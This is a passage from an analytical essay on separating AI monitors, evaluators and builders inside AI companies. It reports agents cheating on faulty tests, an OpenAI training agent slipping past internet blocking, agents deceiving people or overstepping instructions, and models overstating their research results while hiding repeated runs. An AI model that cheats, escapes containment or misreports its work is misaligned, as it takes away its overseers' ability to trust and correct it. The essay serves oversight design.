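A fresh start reduced cheating here too. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat on one problem then moved to a new problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70 per cent of them cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of agents whose first record had been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39 per cent if the first agent had seen an accepted cheat and 32 per cent if its record had been empty.

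The choice of model can matter even more. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. But it was the only Anthropic model in the experiments, and Vaid cites other research in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Vaid's tasks were all programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The results show how readily cheating spreads once it has started, but they are much weaker evidence of how often it starts in ordinary work.

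### How OpenAI watches its own coding agents

OpenAI has described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. At the time, the monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's most powerful models. It covered 99.9 per cent of the agents' traffic and could read everything an agent saw and did, including its written reasoning. People reviewed the more serious cases within 30 minutes.

The monitor flagged everything that employees had reported on their own, as well as things they had not reported. OpenAI concluded that its agents could too readily work around restrictions to finish a task, but it had not detected any sabotage or scheming.

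In a public discussion of the system, one reader objected that OpenAI was using its latest AI to monitor itself, and asked why a scheming model would report its own schemes. The OpenAI researcher who had presented the work agreed that this was a real concern, but argued that the strongest models should do most of the monitoring for now, chiefly because the main fault OpenAI sees in its agents is an obsession with completing the task. The researcher added that several monitors, including older models, check each session.

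This argument is reasonable for the faults OpenAI has found so far. An agent that is trying too hard to finish a task usually leaves plenty of evidence in its reasoning, and a stronger monitor will understand more of it. The absence of detected sabotage is weaker evidence, because a monitor that was poor at recognising sabotage would also find none. Employees' own reports are not a demanding test of a monitor. The researcher said that attacking the monitor to find its weaknesses was a high priority.

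### A stronger monitor or a more independent one?

Older and smaller models make more mistakes than leading models, but they tend to make different ones. In research by Hossain and colleagues, the three leading judges were wrong on about 8 per cent of pairs, and five small open-weight judges were wrong on about 34 per cent. The errors of a leading judge and a small one had a correlation of only 0.07.

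Putting these averages into the escape-probability formula gives a rough idea of what a second judge would add. Suppose a leading model judges 1,000 pairs and gets 80 wrong, and a second judge then judges the same pairs separately.

| Second judge | Errors it catches | Errors it misses | Correct decisions it disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading model from another developer | 32 | 48 | 32 |
| A small open-weight model | 44 | 36 | 304 |

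The small model catches more of the errors, even though it is wrong about four times as often. But it also disputes 304 correct decisions, and somebody has to review each one. The small model is the better second judge if a quick test can settle each dispute, but if each one takes an engineer an hour, the company will probably switch the model off within a week.

Using both monitors would be safer than using either alone, since an error goes undetected only if both miss it. This is the best argument for OpenAI's mixture of new and old monitors. But OpenAI's older models may have much more in common with GPT-5.4 than small models from other companies do, so the older models' errors may overlap with GPT-5.4's more than the table suggests. OpenAI could test this by planting flaws and comparing which ones each monitor misses.

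*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) concludes that accuracy matters more than family, which is a reason not to put independence first when choosing a monitor. The study had 15 open-weight models judge the same factual claims and measured how often two models both accepted a false one. By one method of reading the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families cut the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. By another method, shared acceptance rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. The rate varied much more between individual pairs, from 0.5 per cent for the best to 29 per cent for the worst.

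The two sets of results are compatible. Swapping one model family for another changes the correlation between errors only a little, so a company that gives up much accuracy to do it will usually end up worse off. But a monitor whose errors are almost unrelated to the worker's can be worth having even if it is much less accurate. Gorbett and colleagues also had models judge fixed claims, and they expect that errors may overlap more when models judge one another's work.

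The benefit of adding weaker models also depends on how far ahead the strong models are. Hossain and colleagues compared a vote among the three leading judges with a vote among eleven judges, six leading and five small. On general questions, where the leading models were far ahead, the three judges scored 93.3 per cent and the mixed group 91.5. On safety questions, where the leading models were only a little better than the small ones, the mixed group scored 71.3 per cent and the three judges 68.0. If safety judgments are generally harder for strong models than other judgments, mixed monitoring would be most useful for safety, where it matters most, but two datasets can't establish that.

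A company often has no answer key for measuring shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues suggest asking each model about a claim and its opposite, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more. If two models both accept both claims, they must share at least one error, which can be detected without knowing the right answer. But the method misses every case in which both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. Models trained to be consistent make mostly this kind of error, so a test that finds no shared errors is least informative for them.

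### Ranking the remedies

A company can separate a monitor from the model it watches to different degrees. Tam (2026), in *Verify and Protect Before You Trust*, ranks the options for national statistics offices that use AI to write their software. The weakest is a fresh session of the same AI system, followed by a system from a different provider. The strongest is a check outside AI, such as a published benchmark or a person who had no part in the work. Tam wants offices to use at least a different provider's system before relying on the software. The ranking below has more levels, from least to most separation.

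| Remedy | What it removes | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, fresh context | Leniency towards an action the model has just taken | The model repeats its original mistake |
| Different model, same developer | Faults peculiar to one model | The models share data, training methods and the developer's idea of what is dangerous |
| Different developer | One company's choices and commercial interest | Leading models still share many errors |
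| Rule-based tools and proofs | Reliance on a language model's judgment | The rule or specification is wrong |
| Human judgment formed before seeing the AI's verdict | Reliance on AI altogether | People share some biases with models, and they tire |

A fresh context is so easy to provide and so effective that there is little reason to leave it out, but it addresses only leniency. A model that does not know a command is dangerous will approve it in any conversation.

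Using a monitor from another developer is less certain to help than giving the monitor a fresh context. When Nogueira and colleagues tested AI-written programs, mixing models gave much more protection than any other change they tried. But among the leading judges that Hossain and colleagues tested, coming from different developers made almost no difference to the correlation. Using another developer's monitor is still worthwhile because an outside developer has less to lose if the monitor finds a serious fault, an advantage that error rates don't capture.

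Pombal and colleagues also tried a panel of five judges from different families, which reduced the judges' preference for their own work but did not remove it. The improvement came mainly from including good judges and less from the variety of families.

Rule-based tools fail in different ways from language models. A program that checks whether an agent has opened a forbidden file gives the same answer whichever model the agent uses. But such a tool will also apply a bad rule consistently. The automatic check in Vaid's experiments applied a faulty test exactly as written, and its "accepted" label then encouraged other agents to cheat. Tam warns that if one AI system writes both a program and the test for it, the same mistake can appear in both and cancel out, so the program passes. A person or an unrelated system should therefore write the rules.

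Human judgment comes last in the table because it separates the check furthest from the model, though people are slower than the other options and can miss things that a tool would catch. People are also not completely independent of AI. Spiro compared human forecasts from before ChatGPT appeared with forecasts by the models, looking at the topics on which each had been too confident or too cautious. The patterns were similar, which suggests that the models had learned some human biases from their training data. The comparison covered only five topics, so this evidence is weak.

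Like the second nurse in a proper double check, a human reviewer should record a decision before opening the monitor's report. Disagreements between the decision and the report show where the monitor or the reviewer needs correcting.

People also need to see some of the work that the monitor passed. If a company sends them only flagged cases, they can correct false alarms but will never learn what the monitor misses. To count cheats, Vaid used a program to flag suspicious code. Readers who did not know which experimental group the code came from then checked everything flagged and a random tenth of the rest. These readers were AI models, so the count could still contain errors that the models shared. A company could use the same method with human readers and estimate from the random sample how much its monitor misses.

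## How can a single company separate these roles inside itself?

The people who read a monitor's output usually work for the same company as the people who built the model. Banks have a similar problem when their own staff check their traders. Many handle it with the "three lines" model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors set out in 2013 and revised in 2020.

In a bank, the traders and their managers take the risks and must keep them within limits. A risk department sets those limits and checks whether the traders stay within them. Internal auditors check both groups and report to the board of directors instead of the chief executive. The board should also appoint the head of audit and have the final say over that person's pay and dismissal. Otherwise the chief executive could fire an auditor who brought the board bad news.

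### The three lines in an AI lab

In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), GovAI researcher Jonas Schuett suggested how AI developers could use the model. The table follows his outline and puts evaluators and monitoring staff with the risk team.

| Line | Who belongs to it | What they do | Whom they answer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Research and product teams | Train the model, build in safeguards, repair faults | The heads of research and product |
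| Second | Risk, compliance and security staff, evaluators, monitoring staff | Set the rules, test the model, challenge the researchers | A chief risk officer with direct access to the board |
| Third | Internal audit | Check whether the rules work and whether people follow them | The board, usually through its audit committee |

Internal auditors can review an evaluation without testing the model again. If the evaluators report that a model can't help hackers, an auditor would ask which version they tested, how long they had, and whether anybody changed the pass mark after seeing the score. The auditor would also check that the executive who approved the model received the evaluators' own report rather than a summary by the research team.

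In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett argued that an internal audit team could give the board a more accurate picture of the company's risks and be a contact point for whistleblowers. He also warned that audits slow work down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that auditors can only catch bad practices they are able to recognise. The last problem is serious in AI because few people understand both auditing and how to train a model.

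A company can hire outside specialists to supply missing expertise, but then more people see its secrets. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) lists whether to use them as one of four choices a developer has to make, along with what the auditors cover, how much technical information they see and how often they report. An annual audit suits a bank's payroll, but it could easily miss a model that the company trained in March and replaced in August.

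Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that banks' three lines had become blurred before the financial crisis, and that staff who earned revenue had more status than those who checked them. A lab could have the same problem if its best-known researchers train the models and everyone knows that revenue from a release pays for the next year's computing.

### Who may do what to one model

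A company needs to separate permissions as well as reporting lines, because a person can do damage only if their permissions allow it. The table shows a workable way to divide seven permissions for one model. "Monitor" means the staff who run the monitoring system, and "grader" means the program that scores the held-out tests. The builder controls a separate grader for training.

| Permission | Builder | Evaluator | Monitor | User | Approver |
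|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change training data | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| See held-out tests | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Edit the grader | No | Yes, if a colleague agrees | No | No | No |
| Set monitor thresholds | No | No | Yes, if a colleague agrees | No | No |
| Approve staff use | No | Advises | Advises | No | Yes |
| Approve release | No | Advises | Advises | No | Yes |
| Halt a run | Yes | Yes | Yes | Own session only | Yes |

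Many people should be able to halt a run, because an unnecessary halt usually wastes only some computing time. But restarting a run should require the approver's consent, because a builder who could restart it alone could override a halt by the monitoring staff.

Internal audit has no column because it should hold none of these permissions. An auditor who could set the monitor's thresholds would eventually have to audit their own decision. Auditors do need to read the records of everyone else's actions.

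### One engineer with two permissions

Suppose an engineer on the research team can also set the monitor's alert threshold, perhaps because she helped build the monitor and nobody removed her permission when she changed jobs. The monitor gives each of the model's 10,000 daily sessions a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and raises an alert at 70 or above. On Monday she adds training data meant to help the model finish more tasks. The model also learns to work around restrictions, so by Wednesday there are 120 alerts a day, up from the usual 40. On Thursday she raises the threshold to 85, and on Friday there are 35 alerts.

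The number of sessions that score 70 or more has tripled, but the executive who has to approve the model for staff use sees a chart on which alerts fell from 40 to 35 and concludes that the model has become slightly safer. The engineer may sincerely believe that most of the new alerts were false, but nobody without a stake in the training run has looked at them.

The access records for that week would give her away:

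| Day | Account | Action | Who else approved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Engineer 17 | Added a batch of training data | Head of the research team |
| Thursday | Engineer 17 | Raised the alert threshold from 70 to 85 | Nobody |

An auditor can search the records for any account that has used permissions from two columns of the table on the same model, and will immediately find Engineer 17's. The auditor then counts Friday's sessions that scored 70 or more and finds about 120.

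This works only if the company keeps every session's score, not just the alerts, and the engineer can't edit the records. The records must show who has read a file as well as who has changed it, because an engineer could read a held-out test and write similar training examples without changing the test. Better still, the company could compare each account's permissions with the table every month and remove conflicting permissions before anyone uses them.

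A friend on the monitoring team could approve the new threshold as a favour, and the records would still look correct. Auditors therefore need to read the reasons people gave for a change and look at some of the sessions it affected.

OpenAI has adopted some of these controls. Swipe Insight's *OpenAI Unveils Security Architecture for Frontier AI Model Training* describes a system in which several people must approve access to sensitive resources and any code that goes into deployment. OpenAI had also connected GPT-4 to the system to help limit each person's permissions to those the job requires. In August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was reducing standing privileges, the permissions people hold all the time instead of only for a particular task. It was also improving how it collected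 and monitored its security logs, which the auditor's search requires.

### Treating the model as an insider

The account in those records may belong to an AI agent. If an engineer's agent uses the engineer's login, it has all of the engineer's permissions, and no one can tell from the records which of them made a change. Agents therefore need their own accounts, and the table should apply to them too.

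In October, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a broader version of this argument in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026). He compared a capable model to an employee with access to important systems, who may make mistakes or fall under someone else's control without being malicious. Companies already know how to manage such employees by verifying their identity, limiting their access and recording their actions. Nadella wanted companies to do the same with models, and to "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it".

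The controls on a model's access and actions have to sit outside the model, where it can't alter them. No model should be the only one to verify its own work, and no single model should control both a system's behaviour and the evidence about it. An authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. Nadella encouraged companies to have models test one another, but warned that they could end up with one opaque model watching another. That warning is more pressing because models tend to excuse their own work.

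OpenAI's use of GPT-4 to help assign permissions meets that standard as long as a person makes the decision and the model can't change its own access. Microsoft sells business software and security products, so it would benefit if customers trusted the controls around a model instead of the developer's promises. The argument is still sound, and it applies most strongly to the developers themselves, whose models work close to their own training code.

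### What OpenAI changed in 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to customers. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), reports that both the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to wider use. A Safety Advisory Group can examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

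In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, OpenAI also proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, like those that nuclear and aviation companies prepare. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so it doesn't yet claim to write them.

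A safety case can become a formality if the people who write it already believe the system is safe. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft, which killed all 14 people on board, found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe. A lab could guard against this by having the research team write the case and paying someone on the risk team to look for flaws in it.

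The most concrete change a company can make is to how it halts a training run. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training used a gap in the system blocking its internet access to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before anyone stopped it, according to 日本時事新聞. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the kill switch had failed.

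OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the company's new central system, which can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt. The output also stops if the central system breaks down. The halt acts on the computers that run the model, so it works even if the researcher who wrote the program forgot to include a way to stop it. As a result, a builder can no longer start a run that nobody else can stop.

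The 35 seconds begin only when somebody decides to act. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, the most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams together. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. With both measures in place, an incident like the one in September should end in about 50 minutes even if nobody understands what's happening. The rule sensibly puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, but it doesn't specify which team prevails if the researchers are sure an alert is false and the safety team is not.

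OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work being monitored. If this comes out of the research team's computing budget, the team has a reason to want less monitoring. A separate computing budget for monitoring would give the monitoring staff what IEEE calls financial independence.

The Safety Advisory Group has too many jobs. It recommends safeguards and also settles staff disagreements about whether to publish incidents in which safeguards failed, so its members might have to tell the public that their own advice was poor. The board committee, or an internal auditor working for it, would be a better judge of what to disclose.

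These reviews do sometimes stop a model. In July, OpenAI suspended staff access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not covered. The company restored limited access only after adding new tests and monitoring (OpenAI, *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, 2026). Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company decided in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Cancelling a finished model is expensive, so that decision is better evidence that the reviews work than any organisation chart.

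### Reviewers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic has had some of its risk reports reviewed by both internal and outside reviewers. It published its 2025 pilot report on sabotage with a review by METR, an outside organization, and another by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job is to look for flaws in the company's safety arguments. Publishing an internal critic's opinion is unusual, and it is useful because managers can't quietly soften the opinion later. But the internal team still works for the company whose argument it reviews, and it was METR that publicly found, in May 2026, that one of Anthropic's later reports did not support its own conclusion.

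Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety rules, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model's safeguards were adequate for release. They had to share the decision and the evidence with the board before going ahead. Staff could report breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously, and complaints about the officer could go to the board. Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer. Kaplan knew the models well, but he was helping both to lead the research and to decide whether its results were safe. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy.

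Google DeepMind has relied on committees. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, plans for dealing with a model that approached a dangerous level of ability went to bodies such as its AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most tasks.) Shane Legg, co-founder and chief AGI scientist, led the AGI Safety Council, and the chief operating officer co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council. A committee of senior executives can get things done, which a junior risk team often can't. But in a bank, those executives would count as the managers whose decisions the risk department is supposed to challenge.

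### Shares, chief executives and job moves

Separate managers don't help much if everyone's wealth depends on the same launch. For example, an evaluator might hold $2 million in company shares and think that a bad report would delay a release and cut the share price by 5 per cent. The evaluator would then expect to lose $100,000 by writing it. This conflict would remain even if the evaluator's bonus had nothing to do with the release.

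Shares also give employees a reason to care about the company's future, since a disaster could make the shares worthless. They are therefore a better incentive than a bonus for launching on time, especially if staff can't sell them for several years. But a shareholder can lose only what the shares are worth, while an accident with a dangerous model could do far more harm to other people. Paying the internal auditors and the keepers of the held-out tests in cash instead of shares would be fairly cheap, since there are few of them. Paying a whole safety department this way would be harder, and might lead good people to move to the research team.

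A chief executive can often overrule the people in these separate roles. Somebody has to settle disagreements, and a safety team with an absolute veto might block useful models over trivial risks. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company said in August it would revise, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations that OpenAI's leadership may reject. A board committee oversees the decision, but boards usually learn about a disagreement from the executive whose view prevailed.

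A company can make it harder for its chief executive to hide a decision to overrule the evaluators. The chief executive should be free to stop a release that the evaluators would allow. To go ahead against their advice, the chief executive should have to send the board written reasons and the evaluators' unedited objection, early enough for the board to intervene. Publishing safety limits in advance also helps, because outsiders can see what the company promised before it knew the results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose policies define the abilities that call for stronger safeguards.

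Even a well-informed board may not be able to resist a determined chief executive. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave. Within five days he was set to return, and most of the directors behind the dismissal were leaving. Any director who considers blocking a release will remember this, although the dispute was not over a particular model. The committees that the White House accord asks for would face the same pressure.

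The people who do the checking are even easier to remove. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026 for what it called a "breach of trust", and that the three accused it of putting corporate interests before safety. They also said the dismissals would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*. A company must be able to dismiss an employee who breaks its trust, but managers are poorly placed to decide alone when that employee is also a critic of the company. The board committee could review every such dismissal before it takes effect.

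People who move between teams take their knowledge with them. An evaluator who joins the research team still remembers the held-out tests, so the company should retire those tests and revoke the evaluator's access. A researcher who becomes an internal auditor should wait before auditing their old team, for at least a year under the profession's standards. Evaluators who hope to join the research team later may go easy on its work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers outside assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. A company could apply similar rules to its own staff.

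### Which safety staff can sit with the builders?

Companies have good reason to put many safety staff in the teams that build the models. Those staff learn about a change on the day somebody proposes it, instead of weeks later from a document, and can influence the design while it is still easy to change. A safety researcher who read the settings before the training run might have caught Google's accidental penalty on its model's written reasoning. Researchers are also more likely to take advice from a colleague who helps them fix problems than from a separate department that only raises objections.

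The drawback is that embedded staff come to share the team's assumptions and deadlines. A safety researcher who has spent six months helping to design a safeguard will find it hard to conclude that it doesn't work. If the head of research decides on promotions, the researcher has a second reason to keep quiet.

A company can separate the people who make a model safer from the people who judge whether it is safe enough. Researchers who improve a model's training, design its safeguards or look for faults during development can work inside the research team and report to its head. Because they help build the model, the company should not count their approval as an independent check. The people who keep the held-out tests, control the grader or audit the process need their own managers, and both they and the approver should stay outside the research team.

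Monitoring staff need to work closely enough with the researchers to understand a strange alert at any hour, but they can still report to the head of security, who sets their pay and controls the alert thresholds. A researcher can then explain why an alert is harmless, and the monitoring staff can still halt the run if they aren't convinced.

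## What changes when the developer is also the main user of its unreleased models?

Staff at an AI company usually work with a new model for weeks or months before any customer can. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, gives examples. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026. Even then, Anthropic gave it only to a small group of security partners because it thought a general release would help attackers.

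A model often has more power before release than it will ever have when customers use it. It may work on the company's own code, training computers and security systems, and some staff use versions without the usual safety filters.

### What a public release adds

Once a model is on sale, people use it in ways its developer didn't anticipate and complain when it goes wrong. Independent researchers also test it and publish what they find. Before the release date, evaluators have to finish their work and an executive has to decide whether to approve the release. By contrast, a company can give an unreleased model to its staff without announcing it, and can go from ten users to a thousand without anyone outside knowing.

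In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests could not settle the question because the model did too well on them, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. When it summarised the results, it counted one missing answer as a no.

METR wrote in May that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because Opus 4.6 was publicly available by then, and METR had found no sign, in its own tests or in reports from the public, that the model could automate research in any important field. If Anthropic had used Opus 4.6 only internally, METR would have had no public reports to consider.

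Companies may also keep more of their models to themselves. Delaney and colleagues expect developers to become reluctant to sell a model that greatly speeds up AI research, since competitors could use it too. A safety rule that takes effect only on release would then not cover the models that matter most.

### One company in every role

During internal deployment, the company builds, evaluates, monitors, uses and approves the model itself, unless it chooses to involve outsiders. Its models help with most of these jobs.

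| Role | Who holds it before release | What the company's models do |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | Research staff | Write code and help train other models |
| Evaluator | The company's testers and any outsiders it invites | Score answers and analyse results |
| Monitor | Security staff | Read agents' sessions and flag suspicious ones |
| User | Staff | Write software and run experiments |
| Approver | Executives | Delaney and colleagues want companies to disclose any part that models play |

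The models already do a large share of the development work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, largely because Claude wrote much of it. Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures lines of code, not their quality.

Models also help train other models. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the post-training of a smaller model, Luna, and had saved its researchers several weeks. Post-training is the later stage of training, which shapes how a model behaves. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's 81-page system card, which describes a model's tests and risks, left out Sol's role. Anyone judging Luna's test results would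 want to know about that role, because a model that helped train Luna would be a poor choice to grade it.

If a model that tends to hide its shortcuts writes some of its successor's training examples, the successor may learn the habit. If a copy of the same model also grades the successor's tests, it may not treat the habit as a fault. This can happen without any model intending it. Delaney and colleagues also worry about deliberate tampering by a rogue employee or model with the next model's training data, graders or tests. They warn that the damage could build up from one generation to the next and be hard to detect.

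So far, models seem to be bad at deciding what to test, which is one part of an evaluator's job. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations as part of a larger study by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The staff design evaluations for a living and may have high standards, but the result suggests that companies still need people for this work.

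### METR's look inside four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covers 16 February to 16 March 2026, is the broadest outside study of internal deployment so far. METR studied the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. It assessed each company as a whole instead of a single model so that it could repeat the exercise at regular intervals, regardless of when models were released.

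Each company let METR test its most capable internal model and read the model's raw reasoning. Each also supplied unpublished information on what the model could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. METR wrote each company a private report before publishing the general one.

The companies could not veto the public report, but they could keep their own confidential information out of it, or withdraw silently before approving that information for release. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response. It noted a removal only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note.

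METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that run by themselves without any human knowing or having agreed to it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the agents could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

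These conclusions rest partly on what the agents could do. When progress was easy to check, as in rewriting a program or finding security flaws, agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting an opponent's moves. METR's evidence included six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's own systems to working out how to imitate sunlight.

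METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions in order to finish, or to look as if they had finished. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power. METR observed some of the incidents it studied in its own tests and learned of others from the companies, publicly or in private. Because unreleased models have no customers, METR could not have asked customers about an incident that a company's staff had missed.

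METR admits that it did not design the pilot to hold companies firmly to account, and it wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what the assessor and the public should learn. Even so, its finding about the limits of the agents' abilities is valuable because people outside the companies tested models that no customer could use.

### The autumn assessment of Anthropic

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but as of 5 December it listed no second report on the four companies. It did study one of them, Anthropic, in more depth. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and the use of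 AI.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR was far from certain, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that an outsider who looked only at public models could argue that the pace of progress had not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. The acceleration became clear only after METR added the internal models to the chart. If the pace of progress has doubled, a model kept inside the company for six weeks is as far ahead of public models as one kept inside for twelve weeks would have been before.

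METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic could remove any unpublished information from the report, and that it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The report also includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. That is more open than the rules of the spring pilot, but readers still have to take the main conclusion largely on trust. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is a good reason for another qualified person to read that evidence.

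The study also allowed outsiders to compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it had written privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. In its public risk report in August, the company said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

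The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best guess, so it wasn't a lie, but it left out an important doubt. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR says those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic set that threshold, measured its progress towards it and judged whether its models had reached it. If someone else had done one of those three jobs, a disagreement between 1.97 and 2 would hardly matter.

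### When AI systems report on their own research

Two experiments in 2026 suggest that a company that uses models as researchers should not rely only on what the models write about their results.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave 3,000 hours of AI chip time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and asked them to invent a post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared the results with a technique that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but its method slowed training. When Epoch compared the methods after equal training time, Sol's share fell to 15 per cent, and it had apparently achieved that by copying earlier work. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance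 at all.

The write-ups made the work look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave them more chances of a lucky score, and their transcripts show that they understood this. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both models also overstated how original their methods were.

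A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, did better, but the human researchers' paper was probably in its training data. It rebuilt part of their technique and searched the code it was given for the technique's name, but its write-up left out that the method came from existing work. Owen and Bye can't tell how much of this was intentional. They discovered it because they could read the transcripts and check the scores.

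Kirgis and colleagues found a different problem when they gave the research questions from two unpublished papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8, one question each. The agents had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. They did all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers graded the results as if for a leading AI conference and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. One agent had tried a few signals from inside a model, found none that worked, and concluded that none could. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly all the same ways.

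Unlike Epoch, Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating. The agents dropped their more marketable claims when the evidence contradicted them, and supplied code to reproduce every result. Some of the difference may be because Epoch had asked for a higher score, which a model can get by luck. Although the agents reported their results honestly, their conclusions did not follow from the evidence.

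The agents also had AI reviewers, including a separate agent that saw only the finished paper. This reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human graders later made. But it mixed serious objections with minor ones, and the researching agents responded mostly by adding caveats. An outside AI reviewing tool was more lenient. It recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. Gujarat's factories had also preferred lenient auditors. Since both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether the strict reviewer could recognise a good one.

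Two papers are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, had already answered the same questions their own way, and were co-authors of the study. Epoch tested only one technique. Models are also improving quickly, so these scores will become outdated sooner than the reason for checking the models' work. Careful grading takes experts days, so a company whose agents run thousands of experiments can't do it for each one. The company could have people repeat a random sample of experiments and check every result it plans to use in a safety decision.

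### Risk reports on internal use

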